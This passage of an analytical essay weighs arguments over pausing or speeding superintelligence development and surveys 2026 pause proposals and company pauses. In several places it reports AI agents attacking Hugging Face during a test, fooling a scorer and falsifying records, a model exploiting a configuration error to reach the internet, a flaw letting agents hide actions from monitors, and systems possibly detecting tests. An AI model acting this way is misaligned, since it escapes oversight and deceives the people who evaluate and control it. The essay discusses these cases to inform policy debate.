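Researchers will plausibly learn more from a real system than from theory. But the speeds of safety progress are Bostrom's assumptions, and the case for hurrying depends on them. His models also assume that AGI could cause a catastrophe only when it is launched, not while its developers are still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, pausing to test it before launch would itself be dangerous, and people would need to make a lot of safety progress before AGI existed.

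Timing the pause would also be hard. In *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark writes that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, which does harm if you grab it too early or too late. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to attempt the pause.

Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer stops until a rival catches up. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself. But he says any lead is now only a few months, which might be long enough for the first burst of safety progress but not for the year of fairly fast progress after it. A pause that covered that year would require rivals to agree to stop as well. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were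 idle.

He also warns that a pause which comes too early and achieves nothing could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A pause that exempts national security could move the work into military programmes, which would be less open and perhaps less competent at safety research.

In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Researchers test it each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four tests out of five, while one with a 10% chance passes nine out of ten. Testing can reveal a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish between these two. It still improves the decision about when to launch, because people can launch early after several passes and wait after several failures. However, the model doesn't account for the possibility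 that the system could detect that it was being tested, which would make a pass much weaker evidence of safety.

### The A.I. Dilemma

The economist Charles Jones, who estimated how much a selfish society should spend on AI safety, has also studied how much risk it should accept. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) models a planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The risk therefore accumulates with use, whereas in Bostrom's models it comes all at once.

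Jones's answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming ten times richer, they should not risk their lives for the extra income. But if AI also lowers death rates, they should accept a much larger total risk, because an extra year of life remains valuable even to someone who already has everything she wants to buy.

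Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that, for people alive today, the main reason to accept a high risk from AI is the prospect of longer lives, and that faster growth alone is a much weaker reason.

### Who would gain from an early launch?

The best date for launching superintelligence differs from person to person. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 5% chance of dying in the next year. If she cares only about her own survival, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by roughly five percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the 0.07% annual chance of dying that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everybody. She loses almost nothing by waiting a year, and could reasonably wait much longer if AI were becoming safer.

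Poor and sick people also have more reason to hurry, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that a government which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier launch date. He considers the objection that 70 years make a full life and that anyone who has lived that long has little more to gain. On that view, the young would have the strongest claim, because an early launch might kill them before they reached 70, and the best date would be much later.

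Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people mistake the illness and loneliness of old age for a lack of value in further years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk everyone else's life to do so. Bostrom accepts that many would choose a later AI launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but he expects young people's concern for their parents to roughly cancel this out.

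### What do living people want?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and would find the idea absurd.

He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible. Someone who refuses a 1% risk must either see almost no value in the extra centuries or care about something besides her own lifespan. Many people alive today want humanity to continue, so a policy that counts only living people can still give weight to the future.

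One critic of Bostrom's work pointed out that, in the models, a 20% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 1.6 billion people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the 20% gamble seems worse in one respect, because if it fails, nobody will be left to carry on.

Concern for humanity's survival can greatly lower the break-even point. If people care about it as much as about their own survival, extinction is twice as bad for each of them as an ordinary death, and a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If they care ten times as much about humanity's survival as about their own, the figure is about 0.07 percentage points.

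Bostrom has responded to such criticism by saying that he doesn't think the standpoint he argues from is the right one, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it useful to examine the parts separately. Häggström expected this defence and finds it infuriating. He thinks Bostrom has published an argument that politicians and AI executives could use to justify haste, while postponing the analysis that might count against it.

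Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, and the paper's title does specify "existing people". But the comparison with surgery is easy to repeat without that condition, and a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from being born, as human extinction would.

A surgeon also needs the patient's permission, and Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold such a vote today, and the majority might still impose a deadly risk on billions who refused. But the objection doesn't depend on a perfect procedure, because a few executives who launched superintelligence after calculating that it was good for everyone would be making a decision that nobody had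 authorized them to make.

### Would people really live for 1,400 years?

The high limits in the simplest model depend on superintelligence stopping people from ageing. It might fail, or the treatments might reach only the rich. If there is a 10% chance of lives averaging 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, the limit falls only from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, it is still 25%. This reasoning resembles the longtermist argument from a small chance of settling the galaxy, but it is much less robust, because with a 3% discount rate, a 10% chance of long lives gives a limit of only about 7%.

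Failure might also be worse than death. Bostrom models extinction as the only bad result of a launch, but a dictator with superintelligence could keep his subjects alive in misery for centuries. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a 40% chance of long and happy lives, and a 40% chance of equally long lives that are as bad as the others are good. Its expected value is zero, so people would do better to keep the 40 years they have left.

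People might also live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or narrower AI systems that are safe to use now. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could make the best pause much longer. Suppose again that AGI is five years away, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year until it arrives. If medicine cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI became available, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3.

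He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI takes decades to arrive, but he gives it no probability in his main tables, which makes launching early look better than it should. The possibility of a breakthrough also suggests spending more on ageing research, a policy that both those in a hurry and those who are cautious could support. The research would help people alive today, and the more it succeeded, the less they would lose by waiting for safer AI.

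## What do accelerationists believe, and where do they disagree with longtermists?

Accelerationists want people to develop technology, especially AI, faster and with few restrictions. Some focus mainly on people alive today, as Bostrom did in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. Others hope for a future as vast as the one longtermists imagine, and fear that caution will prevent it.

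### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) formed online in 2022, partly in opposition to effective altruists who warn about AGI. Its best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, posts as Beff Jezos and runs Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start their argument from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

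1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Living things do this well, and more copies of them do it faster, so life that reproduces becomes more likely.
3. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so it becomes more likely too.
4. Companies and states compete for resources much as organisms do. Capitalism moves resources to those most useful to civilisation, which makes it a form of intelligence.
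5. People should help this process along and spread intelligence beyond the Solar System, where most of the free energy is.

They call this following the "will of the universe". They argue against regulation using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which implies that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. They say regulators reduce variety and rely on simple models of a system too complex for anyone to predict. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would rather let people find out through markets what a new technology is good for.

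Even if the physics is right, we can't derive from it what people should do. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her body to feed younger living things. Thermodynamics also gives no reason to prefer any particular speed, since a log releases about as much energy rotting over decades as burning in an hour.

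The appeal to Fisher has a more serious flaw. Variety helps a population because its unfit members die out while others survive. Competition works similarly for products when failures are small, as when a city's ninety bad restaurants close and its ten good ones stay open. But it is a terrible way to find out which inventions are fatal, because if one experiment kills everyone, there is no other civilisation to carry on.

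### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relies more on economics. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says that populations in developed countries are falling and that resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology. He wants markets to guide it, because knowledge of what people want and can make is scattered across the economy, and no central planner could collect it all.

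Marc Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he calls the deaths that would follow from slowing it "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" among the names of what he sees as a sixty-year campaign against technology. He also lists the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe, and blames it for keeping the United States from building far more nuclear power stations.

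The charge of murder makes sense only if faster AI would save more people than it killed, and that is the point in dispute.

Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. This is a good reason to expect companies to invent too little when their inventions are harmless. But a company may also bear only part of the damage its inventions cause, because it can't lose more than it owns.

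In an essay quoted in AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), Andreessen calls it a "category error" to think that AI will decide to kill humanity, because AI is not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival. But the longtermist argument doesn't depend on AI having evolved instincts. OpenAI's agents, which had none, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 because they were trying to pass a test.

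In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. He thinks a ban would come too late because AI consists of mathematics and code, which are easy to obtain. His argument is largely right about models that people can already download, but much less so about new ones that need huge data centres to train.

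### Growth for the sake of the future

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a calmer case in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. He argues that societies should seek the highest growth they can sustain while respecting human rights. Small differences in growth compound. After one century, a country's people are about 7 times as rich if it grows at 2% a year, and 2.7 times as rich if it grows at 1%. After two centuries, they are about 52 times as rich at 2% and 7 times as rich at 1%.

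Cowen also opposes heavily discounting the well-being of people in the distant future, so he shares a central premise of longtermism. He wants growth to last, which gives him a reason to guard against any catastrophe that would end it.

The argument for growth is strongest over a few centuries. At 2% growth a year, people would be about 400 million times as rich after 1,000 years, which is hard to believe. If growth must eventually reach a ceiling, as Greaves and Tarsney think, then a faster start mostly brings the same wealth sooner. A general case for growth also doesn't show that people should speed up the technology most likely to kill them.

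### Barnett's case for speed

In a January 2026 essay, Matthew Barnett gives the most careful argument for accelerating AI. He has a financial interest in the question because he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, but his arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

He argues that nobody can predict how today's policies will affect future generations, not that those generations are unimportant. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so claims about the next billion years deserve very little weight. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because somebody calculated that it would bring enormous benefits in the very distant future.

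Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception because it is permanent. Barnett accepts this for a huge asteroid, which could leave the Earth without complex life. He denies that it applies in the same way to AI, because AI systems that destroyed humanity would remain. His argument from unpredictability therefore depends heavily on his claims about AI successors.

Barnett sets the distant future aside and compares AI's danger to people alive today with its benefits for them, such as better medicine and much higher incomes. He notes that stories about AI causing extinction almost always assume that the AI is extremely capable. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has described AI systems that quickly develop molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett argues that any AI able to do that could also cure ageing.

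This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the power of AI seriously only when counting its dangers. But people can still develop a cure for ageing after a delay, while extinction is permanent. Many people will die before a delayed cure arrives, and Barnett gives two examples of how he would weigh those deaths. The next table gives a check of both examples, based on the current figure of 62 million deaths a year, a population of eight billion, and the assumption that AI would have prevented every death during the delay.

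| Delay | Fall in extinction risk | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided | Barnett's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 percentage points | 62 million | 800 million | Clearly worthwhile |
| 10 years | 1 percentage point | 620 million | 80 million | Not worthwhile |

Barnett says that if AI were delayed by ten years, nearly a billion people would die whom it might have saved from disease and ageing. At the current rate, only about 620 million people die in a decade, including deaths from accidents and wars. The yearly number will rise as the world's population ages, but it would have to average almost 100 million to reach his figure. AI might also fail to save some of the people who die.

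Correcting the number doesn't change either verdict, because one example is far above the break-even point, a risk reduction of about 0.8 percentage points per year of delay, and the other is far below it. Someone could accept both verdicts and still support a two-year delay that lowered the risk by three percentage points, since 124 million people would die during the delay but it would save 240 million in expectation.

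His thresholds support acceleration only if AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and delay would barely reduce that risk. He believes both claims but doesn't put a number on either.

### Would AI successors carry on civilisation?

Barnett says that if AI killed humanity, it would be a catastrophe of replacement. Eight billion people would die, which he considers an absolute disaster. But the AI systems would presumably build their own civilisation and might eventually settle the galaxy. If so, Bostrom's calculation of how many future lives extinction would prevent doesn't apply, because it assumes that nobody would take our place.

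Beff Jezos and bayeslord are more enthusiastic. They have no special allegiance to biological life, and say that consciousness and intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They compare people who insist on the human form to those who once believed the Earth was the centre of the universe.

Longtermists can accept part of this. Greaves thinks that humanity's replacement by other intelligent and sentient beings need not be a catastrophe. This view leaves open whether AI systems would be sentient. Bostrom has described a future of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett objects that this fear rests on an unjustified assumption that only biological brains can have experiences that matter morally.

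The fear doesn't depend on this, though he is right that the assumption needs defending. Someone can believe that a computer could be conscious and still doubt that AI systems designed to do office work would be. Beff Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry by claiming, without evidence, that evolution would favour conscious minds over "zombie" ones. Even Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* suggests that understanding how consciousness arises may require very different physics.

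Conscious successors might also have bad lives or treat others cruelly, but so might our own descendants, so we need to compare how good we expect each civilisation to be. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake and an AI civilisation would be worth 1% less on average, the loss would be equivalent to a trillion lives, over 100 times the number of people alive today. Barnett's argument therefore removes the astronomical stakes only if the two futures have almost exactly the same expected value, or if we have no idea which would be better.

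The second possibility is more plausible, and it fits his general view that nobody can predict the far future. But we would know that the founders of this AI civilisation had just killed eight billion people, which is some reason to expect the worse future from them.

Barnett also thinks supporters of delaying AI must show that a delay would put the world on a permanently better path. If AI systems will eventually run the world anyway, a delay may only postpone the change. Supporters might answer that AI systems could pass their goals on to their successors, in which case a few more years of alignment research could affect those goals for ever. This answer is speculative, as is the expectation that AI systems would settle the galaxy after killing us.

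Some AI catastrophes would leave no AI successors. If terrorists used AI to create a pathogen that killed everyone before machines could run power stations and chip factories by themselves, the AI systems would soon stop working too. Even someone who regards AI successors as our equals has good reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

### Do technologies become safe through use?

Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became much safer as millions of people used them. According to Barnett, wide use revealed faults that engineers fixed in later versions, and pausing to think or running small laboratory tests would have achieved much less. He expects AI to become safer in the same way. Language models have already become better at doing what users want and at following their safety guidelines. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also argued that companies can't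 determine safety in a laboratory and that public use must influence it.

Barnett adds that he sees no evidence that today's AI models only pretend to be well behaved. The attack on Hugging Face six months after his essay makes that harder to maintain, because OpenAI's agents looked for ways to fool a scorer and some falsified records. But the agents don't seem to have been waiting for a chance to seize power, the kind of deception that most worries longtermists. The attack also gives Barnett some support, because the problem became clear only when OpenAI ran the agents in large numbers.

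Learning through use is a good way to deal with most faults in AI, but it can't protect against the one that longtermists fear most, a fault that kills everyone. After an air crash kills a few hundred passengers, investigators can study the wreckage before the next flight, but nobody would survive such an AI failure to correct the next version.

Another difficulty, raised by one reader of the essay, is that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly. Suppose engineers need a year of public use to find a model's serious faults. If a much more powerful model replaces it after six months, they will still be finding the old model's faults when the new model's faults appear. So even if Barnett is right about how technologies become safe, his argument supports releasing AI models early more than it supports replacing them quickly.

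He also prefers a presumption of liberty to a presumption of caution. Restrictions require coercion, and he doubts that humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised much more slowly. He can't think of a historical case where general caution about a hugely important change clearly proved right. But history is a biased sample, because nobody would be left to record a case where a lack of caution killed everyone. Restraint has also worked in smaller cases. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to stop making the chemicals that damage it.

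### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses the ozone layer to argue for a position between the two camps. 80,000 Hours says that his late-2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who feared it.

Buterin agrees with accelerationists that delay can do great harm. Life expectancy rose enormously over the twentieth century despite two world wars, and he thinks regulators have let many people die by approving drugs and vaccines too slowly. But he doesn't think progress automatically solves the problems it creates. Solar power became cheap partly because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research. He also thinks AI differs from inventions like the telephone because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake our own.

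He calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and the main idea is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. Examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, and the kind of satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Cryptography can let someone prove that she is a citizen of a country without revealing who she is. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, shows corrections to misleading posts when people across the political spectrum approve of them.

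Buterin acknowledges that much of this is differential technological development, but he adds a strong distrust of concentrated power. In 2023, a few hundred OpenAI employees could already serve over 100 million customers, and he fears that AI could let an equally small elite control a whole country. When he asked people online whether they would rather let one body monopolise a dangerous technology or delay it for ten years, large majorities chose the delay.

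Defence works best against dangers such as pandemics. People who disagree about the far future can all support air filters. It is much less clear what would defend anyone against a hostile superintelligence, and Buterin himself says that even Mars might not be safe. Decentralisation could also make things worse if attack were far easier than defence. If anybody could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, no neighbourhood could protect itself.

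Buterin has not ruled out pausing AI. Coinlive reports that he proposed a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. A critic called this naive without military force to back it up. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said the same of nearly every plan for dealing with very powerful AI.

Barnett's reply to a reader amounts to an objection to d/acc. The reader had suggested speeding up AI for biology, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett answered that new treatments depend on whole industries. No amount of spending on medical research could have produced MRI scanners in 1925, because nobody could yet make liquid helium on a large scale. He thinks only general-purpose AI agents could build such industries quickly, and the same abilities make those agents dangerous.

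If that is right, people can't have most of the benefits of AI without most of the risk. But d/acc doesn't need to separate the two completely. If specialised AI could provide even a third of the medical benefits at a hundredth of the risk, it would make sense to build it first and develop the rest more slowly.

### Where the camps divide

Accelerationists and people who want to restrict AI both think it will determine the fate of civilisation, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) points out. Another group of critics, many of them academics, dismisses both views as "AI hype". The next table shows where the main positions differ.

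| Question | Cautious longtermists | Barnett | Andreessen and e/acc | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | Likely enough to be a top priority | Extinction is very unlikely | They dismiss the danger as a category error or alarmism | Uncertain, but AI needs unusual care |
| Does delay lower the risk? | Yes, if researchers use the time well | Not by a meaningful amount | No, and it holds back civilisation | Sometimes, but he would rather build defences |
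| Whose lives count? | Everyone's, and most people live in the future | Mainly people alive today, because distant effects are unpredictable | People now and a much larger population later; for e/acc, other forms of intelligence too | People now, and humanity as a whole |
| Would AI successors have value? | Only if they are sentient, and perhaps only if their values are good | Probably | Yes for e/acc; Andreessen expects people to remain in charge | He doesn't want them to replace or rule us |
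| States or markets? | Governments may have to restrain companies | A presumption of liberty | Markets | Neither should put great power in a few hands |

The camps overlap on the third row. Andreessen believes that the Earth could support 50 billion people, and that many more will live on other planets. Fifty billion lives on Earth per century for a million years would total 5 × 10¹⁴, five times Newberry's estimate for Earth. E/acc aims to fill the universe with intelligence, and Cowen wants growth partly for the sake of distant generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also appeal to long-term survival when they argue that faster growth can make humanity safer. By contrast, Bostrom counts only people alive today in his 2026 paper and still recommends long delays under some assumptions.

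A vast future makes haste harder to defend. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" implies that someone who wants life to spread to the stars should accept a ten-year delay for even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Andreessen can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that delay would not reduce the risk at all, or would increase it.

The disagreement therefore depends mostly on the first two rows. A longtermist who became convinced that delay achieves nothing would have no reason to support it, while Barnett would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk enough. Opinions about states and markets matter largely because they influence what people expect a delay to achieve. Someone who thinks officials will abuse their powers, or that rival countries will ignore the rules, will expect little from a pause even if researchers know how they would use the time.

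## What has each side asked governments and AI companies to do?

Most well-known proposals to restrict dangerous technologies do not depend on longtermism. Their supporters usually warn of harm within the next few years or decades, though longtermists can support many of the same measures. The proposals differ more in how much they would stop, and for how long, than in whether they rely on longtermism.

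### Mirror life and dangerous pathogens

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to do. Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or a right-handed form. All known organisms use the same set of forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that somebody could make one within 10 to 30 years. Some of the 38 had spent years trying to make one themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was working on a mirror cell until she changed course in 2023, Common Dreams reports.

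Immune systems, the predators of bacteria, and most medicines evolved or were designed to deal with molecules of the usual handedness, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread through soil and water with little to stop them. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that governments can't watch this technology develop and manage the harm as it appears, because it might already be too late once the first experiment succeeds. It proposes, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, that the United States seek joint restraint with China first, and share research openly so that neither country suspects the other of building a weapon.

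On 28 July 2026, the American government prohibited seven categories of research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and a footnote extends the prohibition to mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy, which also forbids recreating the 1918 flu virus and repeating experiments that adapted bird flu to new hosts. Work done purely on computers can generally continue.

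Even some defenders of risky pathogen research oppose mirror life. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall judge an experiment by whether it addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether scientists can minimise the danger. They conclude that making mirror organisms fails this test, and add that even a remote chance of a laboratory escape matters if it could be an existential catastrophe. By itself that principle would forbid far too much, but it is reasonable here because people would lose so little by not making mirror organisms. Chemists could still make mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, for use in medicine.

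Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, replies that the bird flu experiments fail the same test because nobody has published a proper comparison of their risks and benefits. His argument doesn't depend on existential risk. If a pandemic from such research killed 20 million people, roughly the toll of COVID-19, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for its yearly probability would imply an expected 3,200 to 160,000 deaths a year. The research would have to save at least that many lives a year to be worth doing.

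### Calls to pause or ban AI

Restricting AI is much harder than restricting mirror bacteria, because companies already earn billions from AI and people hope for far more from it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They were worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company within months.

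Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that nobody could have used the extra time well, because studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom similarly assumes that safety research will go much faster once AGI exists. But researchers and officials could have used the time to start work on a reliable way to check whether rivals were keeping to a slowdown. That work didn't require better models, and governments still had no such method by 2026.

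Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They ask for a treaty under which governments would monitor all large collections of AI chips and be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Their argument does not rely on the interests of future generations. Bostrom's simplest model of what benefits living people favours launching superintelligence only if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, so it would also reject a launch that was almost certain to do so. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether their confidence is justified.

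In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, this prohibition would have no fixed length. That avoids restarting development before the danger has passed, but the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree.

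Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned similar demands into a bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train or modify an AI system that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train until the department had enough staff and had written safety rules. GPT-4 probably took about twice that many, so the pause would cover many existing models. Unless officials made exceptions, it could also stop safety researchers from retraining those models to see what makes them misbehave.

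People who recklessly broke some of the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies support it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and both versions went to committee. Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027.

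### Pacing the frontier

Many people inside the companies want something between a ban and a race. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that the number of signatories soon passed 1,290.

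The employees who signed the statement wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, but did not ask for one yet. They said no laboratory could step back alone. OpenAI helped to write the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies can easily endorse a tool that nobody has built, so the signatures are better evidence of how worried the employees were than of what their employers would give up.

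Amodei went further in September. He argued for slowing down immediately because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk backed Amodei's essay.

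These reasons mostly concern people alive now, and Amodei also hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If only deaths among living people count, a delay that long must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. A reduction of that size is plausible on Ord's estimate of the risk, but it is larger than the superforecasters' estimate of the whole risk.

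Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, describes a law that would apply only to the most advanced developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block dangerous ones. A much more capable model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Developers whose models passed certain capability levels would also have to show matching safety improvements before continuing. Amodei gives no figures for these levels and would let an expert agency set them.

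The waiting period would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast each one built the next. A 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When work could restart |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
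| Yudkowsky and Soares | Work towards superintelligence anywhere | No set date |
| Statement of 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Training or changing advanced models; superintelligence | When the new rules exist; never for superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Does not apply |
| Amodei's law | Use of much better models to build their successors; unsafe training and releases | After 60 to 90 days, or when safety has caught up |

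Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, told TechCrunch that the waiting period in Amodei's plan is too short and would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a given model is, so an official test might only give companies "a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their objection is a serious problem for any law based on testing, but it is weaker against a fixed waiting period, which applies whatever the test results are.

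Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, has the opposite worry. He points out that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off, and he expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour. Exempting small companies would protect most start-ups, but it would not protect a start-up that was about to catch up with the leading companies.

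### Have the companies slowed down?

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026, as Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company further isolated its research systems from the internet and expanded its monitoring of powerful models. This monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

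OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company told teams of agents to try to escape from their test environments. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

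These pauses let OpenAI find and repair real faults. But the company decided for itself when it had done enough, and announced the restart only on 23 October. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products, but the two organisations have not checked the repairs.

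Anthropic's pause had not ended by early December. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if security and alignment had not improved enough. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to add more than 100. It is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei says no incident caused the delay.

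He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google has used those weeks to catch up, Anthropic has given up some of its lead for a safer model of its own without slowing the industry much. "Pacing the Frontier" described this problem, which is the best argument for a law that binds every company.

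### Laws and the campaign against them

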